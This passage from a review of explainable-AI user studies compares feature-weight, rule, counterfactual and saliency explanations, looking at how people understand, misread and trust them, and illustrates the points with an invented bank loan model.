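The second comparison comes from *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025), which reports eleven surveys with 818 people. Most of them knew little or nothing about machine learning. Six of the surveys, with 438 people, compared existing displays.

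All six used the same loan model, which had five features: age, education, occupation, weekly working hours and sex. The model was biased, approving 24% of men and 1.4% of women on a test set. Participants saw eight applicants across seven scenarios. The last scenario paired a man and a woman who differed only in sex, and only one of them got the loan.

Four of the displays showed feature weights: LIME, two SHAP charts, and a coloured table from the ELI5 package. The fifth, a ceteris-paribus profile, plotted how the output would change if one feature changed and the others stayed the same. The sixth showed anchors, with example applicants who did or didn't satisfy the rule.

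For each scenario, participants said whether the model would approve the loan, which feature had the most predictive power, and which factors pushed the model towards "yes" or "no". The comprehension score is the total number of correct answers. Other questions measured whether participants thought the model was biased and whether they trusted it.

| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
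|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall chart | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force chart | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

Kaufman and colleagues gave the displays the same feature ranking and contributions, which came from SHAP by default, to isolate the effect of the design. "LIME" in this table therefore refers mostly to a way of drawing weights, and its lead over SHAP doesn't show that LIME calculates better ones.

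The four displays at the top of the table state the size and direction of each feature's effect, while people have to infer both from the anchors and the ceteris-paribus profiles. The gap in scores isn't strictly between weights and rules, because the ceteris-paribus profiles aren't rules and scored almost as low as the anchors.

### What each test rewards

Suppose two officers at the invented bank take both tests. One has the refused applicant's Shapley values, and the other has the anchor "low credit score and high debts".

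| Question | Officer with weights | Officer with the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Did the bank refuse the loan? | yes | yes |
| Which feature counted most? | credit score | can't tell |
| Which way did income push? | against refusal | can't tell |
| Which features are enough for a refusal? | has to estimate | score and debts |

Kaufman and colleagues asked the first three kinds of question but not the fourth. Their scoring also put most of the weight on the direction of the features, which an anchor isn't designed to show. Direction accounted for 27.8 of LIME's 41.2 points, or about two thirds, while 7.7 came from the loan decisions and 5.7 from the strongest feature.

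Readers can easily go wrong when they try to infer from an anchor which way each feature pushed the prediction. The invented bank's other rule for this refusal is "low credit score and good income", and most people would probably conclude, wrongly, that the good income pushed towards refusal. They would lose a point on the comprehension test even though the rule is correct.

Anchors do give the loan decision, so that question is a fairer comparison. But guessing would get about four of the eight applicants' decisions right. Unless people with anchors did worse than guessing, this question accounts for fewer than four points of the 18-point gap between LIME and Anchors. The other two questions must account for the rest.

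The researchers acknowledge part of this problem. They note that ceteris-paribus profiles aren't meant to show feature importance, and that they couldn't ask questions better suited to the profiles because the weight displays lacked the information needed to answer them. Similarly, a question about which details could change without affecting the decision would have suited people who saw anchors, but LIME doesn't directly provide the answer.

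One of their follow-up experiments supports this reading. They added explicit values for the model's output and each feature's effect to the ceteris-paribus profiles. These values appeared when people moved the mouse over the chart. Comprehension rose by 0.68 standard deviations. The profiles were otherwise unchanged, so much of the original deficit probably came from people having to infer values that the other displays showed directly.

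The feature-ticking test favours rules, though less obviously. An anchor has a definite list of features, whereas LIME can give a weight to every feature, so Delaunay had to decide where LIME's list should end. The procedure ranked the weights by absolute value and found the first one that was less than half the size of the one before it. It then grouped that feature and all the smaller ones into a single item, "other features".

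With weights of 45, 25 and −10, this procedure would keep the credit score and debts but not income, because 10 is less than half of 25. An officer who also ticked income would be right that the bank's model used it, but her precision would fall to two thirds. The officer with the anchor would lose as much precision by ticking income, but he has less reason to tick it because, unlike a bar for "other features", a rule with two conditions doesn't suggest that the model used something else.

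A short list is also easier to copy. In the thesis's obesity example, the rule has three conditions, while the LIME explanation names five features. However, a short list is harder to match by chance. Someone who ticked features at random from the 15 available would average a precision of one third for a list of five and one fifth for a list of three. The counterfactual in the same example names two features, and counterfactuals had the lowest precision of the three kinds of explanation.

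List length therefore can't fully explain why rules succeeded. The wording of the task probably also helped, because participants had to identify the features the model used, and a rule reads like an answer to that. A counterfactual doesn't show whether features other than the ones it changes also mattered. Delaunay suggests that people filled this gap with their own ideas about obesity.

The results of earlier comparisons also depended on the question. Rawshan and colleagues reviewed them and found that no type of explanation was always best, and that results seemed to vary with the task and the data. They point out that weights show which attributes have more influence but not how to change a decision, while rules give explicit thresholds.

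### What is left of the disagreement

Some of the advantage of rules in the first study seems real. With LIME, median precision was just over 0.5, so nearly half of a typical participant's ticks were for features the explanation hadn't named. The cut-off for "other features" may account for some of these ticks, but people were also drawing on their own beliefs. Delaunay suspects that they distrusted the explanation or expected the model to be more complicated. People shown rules kept closer to what they had read. This makes rules useful for conveying a few features accurately, although it doesn't show that people knew what else the model had used.

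Some of LIME's advantage in the second study may be real too. People who saw LIME got an average of 7.7 of the eight loan decisions right, significantly more than people who saw other displays. But LIME also includes a bar chart of each outcome's probability, which participants singled out as helpful, and a designer could add the same chart to an anchor.

*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) scored people against a fictitious system whose reasoning the researchers had fully specified, which neither of the earlier studies did. The system advised people with type 1 diabetes to take a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual. It followed simple rules, such as recommending a higher dose after less than six hours of sleep. Because the researchers wrote the rules, they knew which factor was decisive in each case.

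Forty-five people without diabetes studied 18 situations. One group saw rules stating when the system's advice would change, another saw similar past cases, and a third saw no explanation. All three groups then predicted the system's advice in 30 new situations without explanations and, for each, picked the decisive factor from the three shown.

People who had studied rules were better than both other groups at picking the decisive factor (p < 0.001), but neither kind of explanation significantly improved participants' predictions of the advice (p = .264). Some participants said they found it difficult to apply the explanations to new situations.

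This is fairly good evidence that rules help people learn which factor matters, and that knowing this is not enough to predict a system's behaviour. However, the group without explanations already identified the decisive factor nearly 70% of the time, perhaps because the situations were too intuitive. The system also consisted of simple thresholds, so rules could describe it exactly. And the experiment didn't include feature weights, which might have helped people just as much.

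Asking people how well they understood the model would not have reliably shown whether they could identify what it relied on. Participants who had studied the insulin rules reported more understanding than those without explanations, but van der Waa and colleagues found no significant correlation between reported understanding and either test. Delaunay likewise found no correlation with precision or recall. There was a modest correlation in the loan surveys (r = 0.33).

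### Seeing the bias

Someone who identifies what a model relied on may not like it. In the loan surveys, people with higher comprehension scores tended to trust the model less (r = −0.28). Kaufman and colleagues suspected that this was because they noticed the bias, and checked with a mediation analysis, which splits a relationship into a direct part and a part that runs through a third variable:

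1. Each additional point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias.
2. Each additional point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust.
3. Multiplying these gives an indirect effect of about −0.63 points of trust for each point of comprehension.
4. The remaining direct effect was +0.05, which is not significantly different from zero.

Perceived bias accounts for the whole negative relationship between comprehension and trust, at least statistically, but this doesn't establish that a clearer display causes distrust. By these figures, the 18-point gap in comprehension between LIME and Anchors should produce a gap in trust of more than ten points, but the actual gap was 3.7 points. Much of the correlation probably comes from differences between people who saw the same display. For example, more attentive participants may both answer more questions correctly and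 judge the model more critically.

The researchers therefore ran three experiments to test for causes, each comparing two versions of a survey. The first was the one that added explicit values to the ceteris-paribus profiles. The second used a new display that combined the features that seemed to help comprehension. One version of the survey used it to explain the biased model, and the other used it to explain a model trained to approve men and women, and older and younger people, at similar rates. The third kept the biased model and compared a simpler version of the new display with a busier one, in which extra plots appeared when the mouse hovered over it. The table shows the effect of each change, measured in standard deviations.

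| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit values added | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Fairer model | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Busier display, same biased model | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The first experiment shows that a display can change all three measures, but not that the change in comprehension caused the changes in the other two. In the second, the fairer model probably also made different decisions about some applicants, and people may have trusted it more for that reason. The third is the best evidence that perceived bias itself affects trust, because the model stayed the same and comprehension hardly changed. But a busier display might raise trust in other ways, for example by looking more sophisticated.

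The third result is also the most troubling, because it means that a designer can make people trust a discriminatory model more by adding plots to its explanation. People were right to have little trust in this model, so the lower trust scores for LIME and the SHAP force chart hardly count against them. The results don't show that comprehension reduces trust in general, because none of the surveys compared a clear explanation of the fair model with an unclear one.

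The scores for perceived bias also need careful interpretation, because one of the questions was whether the model included potentially discriminating factors. With only five features, a list of weights will normally include sex, and seeing it there makes people more likely to answer "yes". An anchor may leave sex out if the other conditions already make the prediction very probable. This could be why people perceived less bias with anchors than with any of the weight displays. But some participants called even the fair model discriminatory because its inputs included sex and age, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean people had worked out how the model treated women.

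Participants' own prospects affected their trust more than any of these design changes. Those who expected the model to give them a loan, or who expected a refusal and agreed with it, trusted the model more by 1.26 standard deviations, almost three times the effect of making the model fairer.

The obesity and recidivism study provides much weaker evidence about trust than about precision. Delaunay reports that the display affected people's confidence but the type of explanation did not. On the obesity data, people who initially disagreed with the model became more confident in their final answer if they saw a chart (p < 0.01), but there was no such effect on the recidivism data. The thesis tests six possible influences on six measures of trust, and only two of the 36 results are significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce.

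The other significant result was that the combination of explanation and display affected how often people switched to the model's answer on the obesity data. People given no explanation or a counterfactual were more likely to switch than those given weights or rules. Delaunay notes that trust tended to be higher where comprehension was lower, as in the loan surveys. The participants' comments suggest a similar reason, which is that people can object to what a tool relied on only if they know what that was. One participant objected that the recidivism tool "put too much emphasis on previous arrests".

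Explanations had the opposite effect in a second insulin experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, with 45 new participants. The system's advice was now wrong in a third of cases, and participants learned this from feedback during training. Those who saw rules or examples followed the advice more often than those who saw no explanation, but they didn't make significantly more correct decisions. People find little to object to in a rule about sleep or temperature, even when the advice that follows from it is wrong.

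## How people misread weights and subsets

Misreading an explanation here means drawing a conclusion it doesn't support. People can do this even when the explanation is correct and they can repeat it accurately. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) separates such failures from technical ones. Some users resist an explanation because its format or content isn't what they expected, while others accept it but interpret it through their own cognitive biases.

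### One refusal, two false conclusions

Another applicant at the invented bank has a low credit score, high debts and a very high income. She gets 20 + 40 + 20 − 20 + 10 = 70 points, well above the 45 at which the bank refuses. Relative to the average applicant, her Shapley values are 45 for the score, 25 for the debts and −20 for the income. Her only minimal sufficient subset, in the strict sense, is the low score with the high debts, because the bank refuses any applicant with both, whatever their income.

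| Explanation | Tempting conclusion | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Score +45, debts +25, income −20 | "Without the debts I'd have 70 − 25 = 45 points, so clearing them won't get me the loan." | With average debts she gets 40 points and the loan. |
| Low score and high debts | "My income played no part. If I clear the debts, I can also take a job with average pay." | With average debts and an average income she gets 60 points and a refusal. |

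High debts add 30 points for someone with a low credit score and 20 for someone with an average one. The Shapley value of 25 is halfway between, so it doesn't match the effect of clearing the debts for any applicant at this bank. The subset leaves out income because this applicant would have been refused at any income, but income would decide the outcome if the debts were cleared.

The first refused applicant, whose income was only good, could receive the same subset as her explanation. If she cleared her debts, she would still have 50 points and be refused. Clearing the debts helps only one of the two applicants, even though the same two conditions are enough for both refusals.

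### From a weight to a change

Sarpong and Commey list false claims that have appeared in published applied papers. One is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's weight. Another is that a feature with a larger weight matters more to the real outcome the model predicts. By that reasoning, the bank's weights could show that credit scores matter more than debts for whether people repay. But the weights describe the model, which may be wrong about borrowers.

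Changing an entry on the application also differs from changing the applicant's circumstances. If she pays off her debts, her credit score may rise too, and no weight for debts includes that effect. *FADO* (2026) introduces a method that estimates how an outcome would change, on average, if someone intervened on each feature, and ranks the features accordingly. Its tests on five small simulated systems show that this ranking can differ from SHAP's. SHAP can show which features a model uses, but someone deciding what to change needs the ranking based on interventions.

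Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, measured how often people go beyond an explanation in this way. They showed 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, four kinds of explanation for a model that predicted the risk of a disease. The model was a decision tree for half of the participants and a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, for the other half. Both models are simple enough that the researchers could be sure the explanations were accurate.

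For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". One was about information in the explanation, and the other was about something related that could not be determined from it, so its correct answer was "cannot infer". For feature importance, for example, the second statement was that raising someone's BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk. Participants could not infer this because the bars showed how much the model relied on each feature overall, but not whether higher values raised or lowered the predicted risk.

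| Explanation | Content | Correct on stated information | Correct on unstated information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | how much the model relies on each feature | 68% | about 20% |
| Decision surface | map of predictions as two features vary | 85% | about 24% |
| Counterfactual | smallest change that gives a better result | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | the tree or formula itself | 50% | about 27% |

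The approximate figures come from the coefficients of the researchers' regression. Guessing at random among the three answers would be right a third of the time, so people did worse than chance on the unstated information for every explanation except the counterfactual. This may be partly because people tend to assume that a survey question has an answer, and so were reluctant to choose "cannot infer". On average they chose it fewer than two times in eight, although it was correct four times.

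People who were wrong about the unstated information were also more confident than those who were right. The difference was significant for feature importance and model architecture. It isn't surprising that people who answer "cannot infer" feel less sure, but it means that low confidence doesn't indicate this kind of error.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that the easier an explanation is to understand, the more readily people misread it. Their evidence is weaker than the title suggests. Only the counterfactual explanation differed significantly from the others on unstated information. The model architecture was the hardest to understand, yet people over-interpreted it about as often as the two easy explanations. People who did well on the stated information were not clearly better or worse on the unstated information. A safer conclusion is that understanding what an explanation contains does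 little to stop people from reading more into it.

The feature importance in this study was also a single unsigned ranking for the whole model, whereas an additive explanation gives signed weights for one prediction. In *Explanation Navigator*, a later study that used SHAP weights for individual cases, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. Participants saw the weights, a counterfactual, and a curve showing how the score would change as one feature varied. They generally read these correctly when the explanation contained the answer. When it didn't, they often made a plausible assumption about how the explanation worked and answered from that, for instance by treating the shape of a curve as evidence of the feature's importance.

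The nine participants did not reliably correct mistakes they had already made when they were given all the explanations together, or a chatbot that chose a suitable one for each question. Nine interviews are few, but the finding makes sense, because someone who believes that a chart has already answered the question has no reason to look for the answer in another one. In response, the researchers built a chatbot that first says why the current explanation can't answer the question and then offers one that can. In an online experiment with 316 people, it significantly improved their ability to recognise which questions SHAP weights and the curves leave unanswered.

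### From one case to every case

A local explanation covers one prediction, but people want to know how the model behaves in general. In a study by Chromik and colleagues, which Xuan and colleagues review, people formed beliefs about a whole model from the weights for single predictions. In the invented bank example, someone who has seen the weight of 25 for debts may wrongly expect high debts to add 25 points to everyone's score, when they add 20 or 30 depending on the credit score.

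Displays can encourage this error by attaching conditions to the weights, as LIME does when it labels each bar with a range of values. In an experiment in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023), one apartment counted as cheap partly because a feature lay between 0.26 and 0.36, and another partly because the same feature lay below 0.26. Each range only describes where a particular apartment falls, but participants found the two explanations inconsistent, as they would be if the ranges were general rules for cheap apartments.

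An ordinary bar chart of weights has no bar for the interaction between credit score and debts, so a reader has to know that the two may interact. Displaying the interaction may not be enough for readers to understand it. *FINCH* (2025) tested a tool that shows how a prediction changes as the user adds features one at a time. The participants, all very experienced with machine learning, quickly understood the display for a single feature. They all struggled with the display of interactions, and only three eventually felt they understood it.

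### When appearance stands for importance

Readers of a bar chart judge importance by length, and the length depends on the scale. If the bank's software always stretched the longest bar to the full width of the screen, a weight of 3 points in one chart could look as large as a weight of 45 in another.

Jalali and colleagues found this problem with SHAP. They gave 46 people with a background in machine learning or data science either LIME or SHAP explanations of three apartments that a neural network had classified as cheap. Participants then answered questions about how the features affected the prediction for two more cheap apartments. The network was confident about one, while the other was close to the boundary between two price classes. A correct answer earned two points and a wrong one lost a point.

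| | Far from the boundary | Near the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 8.18 | 5.55 |
| LIME | 5.42 | 6.00 |

SHAP's score fell significantly, while LIME's small rise was not significant. Jalali and colleagues note that SHAP's chart shows long bars even when every feature contributes very little, and eight participants said the changing scale had misled them. They recommend a fixed scale, which seems sensible. However, each column of the table is based on a single apartment, and everyone saw the two apartments in the same order, so something other than the scale may have lowered the score. SHAP had also scored higher than LIME before the fall, and ended up roughly level with it.

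People didn't notice that the second apartment was harder. Of the 20 who gave an opinion, 15 thought the first was harder, and none of those 15 answered the questions about the second correctly.

*The explanation dialogues* (2025) studied what explanations need to provide under European data-protection law. Two of its expert participants thought that SHAP charts might be "cognitively misleading", but another found that they made the model understandable.

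Highlighted text shows weights by colour instead of length, which causes its own distortions. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from reviews, with every word in some shade of red. The crowdworkers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, from 1 to 7. The shades were random, so only the shade should have affected the ratings. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to the ratings to find out what affected them.

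| Property | F statistic | p |
|---|---|---|
| Shade of the word | 728.9 | < 0.0001 |
| Rank of the shade within the sentence | 4.4 | < 0.0001 |
| Length of the word | 4.2 | < 0.0001 |
| Place of the sentence in the experiment | 2.1 | 0.0001 |
| Length of the sentence | 1.8 | 0.0001 |
| Positive or negative meaning of the word | 1.6 | 0.0065 |

An F statistic measures how strongly the data support an effect, not its size. But the shade also changed the ratings much more than anything else did. People read the colours more or less correctly, with small, systematic errors.

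Participants rated longer words as more important, up to about eight letters, probably because longer words have a larger coloured area. They rated words in long sentences as less important. Ratings rose gradually during the experiment. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than neutral ones, which suggests that people were partly rating how important they themselves found the word. One participant gave a red full stop a 3 because they couldn't see why a full stop would matter.

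This last error is the most serious for anyone checking a model. If a sentiment classifier relies on full stops, the highlighting should reveal this, but readers will tend to discount the evidence.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model. They repeated it again in English with real weights from integrated gradients, the straight-line method of Sundararajan and colleagues. Word length distorted the ratings in all three experiments, but the other effects were inconsistent. In German, capital letters also raised the ratings, by 0.41 on the statistical model's underlying scale for an initial capital and by 1.91 for a word entirely in capitals, although the second estimate is very uncertain.

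Two corrections each solved one problem. Bars above the words, with a fixed top and bottom, removed the effect of word length but not the effect of a word's rank within its sentence. The other correction made the colours paler where the statistical model predicted that people would overrate a word and darker where it predicted that they would underrate it. This stopped the ratings from drifting over time, but it replaced the old distortion from word length with a new one that was just as large. On this evidence, bars are the better choice, provided that their scale stays the same across explanations.

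The colour of nearby words also affects how important a word seems. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, had 100 people rate words in Wikipedia sentences. In a phrase such as "New York", a dark "New" can make "York" seem more important, which psychologists call assimilation. If the neighbouring word is unrelated, its dark colour makes the word seem less important by contrast.

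These effects are weak. With random colours, the F statistic was 581 for a word's own shade, 1.5 for an unrelated word on its left and about 0.5 for two other kinds of neighbour, both only just significant. With real SHAP values, the influence within phrases came from the word on the right instead of the left. Jacovi and colleagues describe their study as a proof that such influence exists, and it doesn't support much more than that. Still, because people read phrases, the influence is a reason to doubt whether single words are the right unit for highlighting.

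### "Enough" and "needed"

A sufficient subset is easy to state as a rule: if the credit score is low and the debts are high, the bank refuses the loan. Two conclusions follow from this. An applicant who meets both conditions gets a refusal, and an applicant who gets the loan doesn't meet both. Two other conclusions don't follow, though many people find them natural:

- An applicant who doesn't meet both conditions gets the loan. Logicians call this denying the antecedent.
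- An applicant who was refused must have met both conditions. This is affirming the consequent.

In both inferences, people treat conditions that are enough for a refusal as if they were necessary. Psychologists have routinely studied these inferences for decades, and people accept them less often when they can think of another way the same result could come about. This is another reason to show more than one minimal subset when there are several, as there were for the first refused applicant.

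In conversation, it is often reasonable to take "if" to mean "only if". "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars" normally implies that there is no money without mowing, since a speaker who meant to pay anyway would have no reason to mention the lawn. The linguists Michael Geis and Arnold Zwicky called this conditional perfection in 1971. An algorithm that searches for sufficient subsets doesn't check whether the prediction would stay the same without them, so its rules don't imply that the prediction would change if their conditions weren't met.

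People seem to use rules in this way when they try to change a prediction. Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 students to think aloud, and one strategy they identified was picking a threshold in the decision tree and moving a value across it. That is a sound way to change the tree's answer, but an anchor has no other branch to move to. The inference can still be right by luck, as it was for the review that lost the word "bittersweet".

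Ordinary explanations with "because" are ambiguous in the same way. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, note that a cause people cite may be necessary or only sufficient, but when people imagine how things could have gone differently, they tend to undo a necessary cause. They tested 127 volunteers on an app that predicted whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. One group learned from causal explanations, such as that John was over the limit because he drank five units, and another from counterfactuals, such as that he would have been under it if he had drunk three.

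In a later test without explanations, the counterfactual group predicted the app's answers better than a group that had seen no explanations, but no better than the causal group. Perhaps people in the causal group inferred from "because he drank five units" that "with fewer units he'd have been fine". That inference would not have misled them in this experiment, because the explanations named a feature that was critical to the result. With a minimal sufficient subset, the same kind of inference can produce false predictions.

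### What people infer from an omission

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners expect a speaker to give as much information as the conversation requires and no more. They therefore draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. In a test item from *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026), someone asks Betsy how Alex's performance at a talent show was, and she replies, "Alex sang a song." The expected interpretation is that the performance was dull.

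People also assume that when a machine leaves something out, it does so for a reason. In *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), 114 people had to detect problems in a monitoring task with the help of an AI assistant. In one version, the assistant left out whatever the user could already work out from an earlier briefing. People understood these incomplete alerts sooner than full ones and almost as reliably, and they detected more problems. Their assumption served them well because the designers had built the assistant to omit what users could already infer.

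A method that finds minimal subsets, by contrast, omits features because the prediction holds without them. An omitted feature may still have counted strongly for or against the output, as the very high income did. A reader who expects the bank to mention everything relevant will conclude that it ignored her income. Six of Meza Martínez's participants misread anchors this way.

Readers are less likely to make this error with weights, but only if the display shows all of them. If a LIME chart shows only a few features, a reader could easily assume that the missing ones have a weight of zero.

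Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, give the fullest account of what people may read into a highlighted extract. They start from the observation that people explain behaviour by beliefs and goals, even when they watch moving shapes on a screen. Someone who sees highlighted words will therefore imagine why the model "chose" to highlight them. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two likely stories:

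| | As a summary | As evidence |
|---|---|---|
| When did the model pick the words? | before deciding | after deciding |
| Are the words enough for the decision? | yes | yes |
| Do they include everything that informed it? | yes | not necessarily |

Only the summary story justifies the inference that the other words played no part.

Whether words are selected before or after a decision matters most in two-stage systems, where a selector picks some words and a predictor sees only those. The selector appears to summarize the text before the predictor decides, and in one sense the highlighting is perfectly faithful, because the predictor uses no other words. But developers usually train both stages on the final task, so the selector may in effect make the decision and then pass on whatever words will lead the predictor to the same answer.

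Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented review of a film about the history of Iran, in which the reviewer was "only disappointed that it's so short". Suppose the selector classifies the review as negative because of the word "Iran", and would have classified it as positive if the film had been about Hawaii. If it passes only the word "disappointed" to the predictor, the predictor also classifies the review as negative. The user sees what looks like an innocent mistake about one word and doesn't learn about the bias against Iran.

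Jacovi and Goldberg also looked for signs of hidden decisions in real systems. They trained a separate network to guess each system's prediction from only the positions of the highlighted words. For one system, it guessed correctly on 69% of film reviews, where chance would give 50%. On news articles with four possible topics, it guessed correctly on up to 42%, where chance would give 25%. The positions therefore carry some information about the decision, though they acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictor uses it.

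Their proposed solution reverses the order:

1. The predictor makes its decision from the full text.
2. The selector picks an extract.
3. The predictor runs again on the extract alone, and the extract counts as an explanation only if the decision is the same.

The third step is the basic test for a sufficient subset. An extract that passes does support the decision, so it can truthfully be presented as evidence, but the test doesn't reveal everything that influenced the decision. If "disappointed" by itself also produced a negative rating, it would pass, and the influence of "Iran" would remain hidden. The proposal works only if readers take the extract as evidence, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue from psychology without testing how readers interpret it. Adding a line such as "other words may also have influenced this result" would be easy to try, and learning what an explanation left open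 helped people a lot in the credit-card experiment.

### Using a rule where it doesn't apply

An officer at the invented bank who has just learned the rule "low credit score and high debts" may next meet someone with a low score and average debts. He might predict approval because one condition fails, or refusal because the case looks similar. The rule supports neither prediction. (The bank would refuse this applicant unless she had a very high income.)

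People seem to avoid this error fairly well when they can say they don't know, as the students in the original anchors experiment could. Someone who has to decide on every application doesn't have that option. It also helps that the conditions are visible, so anyone can check whether they hold.

A second boundary is invisible to readers because an anchor's precision depends on the inputs that the method sampled, and the rule looks the same if the population changes. At the bank, the rule "low credit score" fails only for applicants with average debts and a very high income. If an advertising campaign attracted so many of these people that they made up half of the low-scoring applicants, the rule would be right only half the time, and the officer could not tell this from its wording.

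### Are the shortest extracts the most helpful?

A minimal subset leaves readers the most to fill in for themselves, but developers of highlighting methods have often assumed that short extracts are the easiest to understand. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* They built a two-stage system, LimitedInk, that can extract any chosen share of a text and classify the text from that extract. They used it to extract 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the words from each of 100 film reviews. For comparison, they took random words of the same total length from each review.

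In all, 110 crowdworkers saw the extracts with everything else hidden and guessed whether each full review was positive or negative. Nobody saw the same review twice, so no one could piece it together from different extracts.

When shown 10% of the text, people were right 61% of the time with the system's extracts and 63% with random words. The gap is too small to show that the extracts were worse, but there is no sign that they were better. As the extracts grew longer, people began to do better with them than with random words. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 for perfect answers.

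| Share of the text | Negative reviews: extract | Negative reviews: random words | Positive reviews: extract | Positive reviews: random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The gains began to level off at around 40%, more than the 10% to 30% that most earlier studies had extracted from the same reviews.

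In an example from Shen and colleagues, a model can classify a review correctly from 20% of its words by relying on "life-affirming", even though the reviewer wrote "not" before it. A person who sees an extract that omits the "not" cannot reliably tell what the reviewer thought, and one who later reads the whole sentence will wonder why the model relied on that word.

These results don't apply directly to minimal sufficient subsets. Shen and colleagues fixed the length of each extract in advance and didn't check whether fewer words would have been enough for the model. They also chose only reviews that the model had classified correctly, so a participant who understood the review would predict the model's answer without understanding the model. And most real displays highlight words within the full text, where a reader can still see the "not". But the experiment does show that words can be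 sufficient for a model without being sufficient for a person, so an algorithm that selects only as many words as the model needs will often give a reader too few.

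## How display affects trust and reliance

The loan officers at the invented bank might be allowed to overrule the model. An officer can say she trusts it but not follow its advice, or follow its advice without relying on it appropriately. Researchers also measure her confidence in her own final decision. An officer who copies every answer of a good model will usually be right, so following advice is easy to mistake for appropriate reliance.

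In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction for each case from the language model GPT-4o. Some also saw its one-paragraph explanation of the prediction, in neutral or more persuasive wording. People who saw the neutral explanation followed the predictions more often than those who saw only the predictions (p = 0.03). But they weren't significantly more accurate, and their confidence was no better a guide to whether they were right. An exploratory analysis suggests that agreement with wrong predictions rose at least as much as agreement with right ones.

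The accuracy result is less surprising given that GPT-4o was right in about 70% of cases. If an explanation makes people five percentage points more likely to agree with any prediction, they gain 3.5 points of accuracy where the model is right and lose 1.5 where it is wrong, for a net gain of two points. That gain would be hard to detect with 80 people per type of explanation, and it would come from following the model more often, not from judging its predictions better.

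Trust can also diverge from the other measures. In the loan surveys, for example, people who better understood the biased model tended to trust it less.

### Charts and text

To isolate the effect of display, researchers have to keep the content of the explanation the same. Rago, Vivek and colleagues (2024) partly did this in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, using two kinds of feature weights, SHAP and occlusion. Occlusion measures how much the output changes when a single feature is reset to its baseline value and the others are left alone.

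The first refused applicant at the invented bank has 80 points. With an average credit score she would have 30, so her low score gets an occlusion weight of 50. Her high debts get 30 and her good income gets −10. These weights add up to 70, although she is only 60 points from the average applicant, because the extra 10 points for combining a low score with high debts count towards both weights. Occlusion weights therefore aren't an additive explanation, but each still has a plain meaning. For example, clearing her debts would take 30 points off her total.

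Rago and colleagues used QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer from symptoms and other details. One of their fictitious patients had a predicted risk of 31.9%, and her six listed occlusion weights added up to about 108 percentage points. The participants were 99 members of the public and 69 medical students. Each saw SHAP charts for two patients and occlusion weights for two others. Half saw the occlusion weights as a bar chart, and half as a list of short statements. The table shows the results for members of the public.

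| | SHAP chart | Occlusion chart | Occlusion text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the most important feature, high-risk patients | 80.8% | 85.1% | 88.5% |
| Named the most important feature, low-risk patients | 45.5% | 57.4% | 90.3% |
| Self-rated understanding (0 to 10) | 5.67 | 5.62 | 6.57 |
| Trust in the explanation (0 to 10) | 4.95 | 5.20 | 5.47 |

The occlusion text got significantly higher ratings than the SHAP chart for both understanding and trust, while the occlusion chart did not. Rago and colleagues suggest that people may have liked the text more than the occlusion method. Only the occlusion chart and text (the last two columns) have the same content. Compared with that chart, the text significantly improved self-rated understanding (p = .030) but not trust (p = .530). The medical students did not rate the occlusion text and chart significantly differently on either measure, and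 they trusted only the occlusion chart significantly more than the SHAP chart. This is weak evidence that text by itself makes people trust an explanation more.

The design also lacks a condition that shows SHAP values as text. Rago and colleagues thought a full description of Shapley values would be incomprehensible and a simplified one would be unfair to the method. The concern about unfairness seems overstated, since their SHAP charts already came with a simplified description.

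Many people couldn't tell which bar was longest in the charts for low-risk patients (second row of the table), which is a more striking result than the ratings. These charts all used the same scale, which left some with very short bars. Text avoids this problem because it states the numbers. Jalali and colleagues had recommended a fixed scale to stop small weights from looking large, but it can also make them hard to compare.

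Rago and colleagues also tested whether people knew what the percentages meant by asking them to pick the right description from four. Medical students shown occlusion weights were the only group that did reliably better than guessing. Members of the public rated their understanding at around 6 out of 10 but did about as well as chance, even though every explanation had come with a description.

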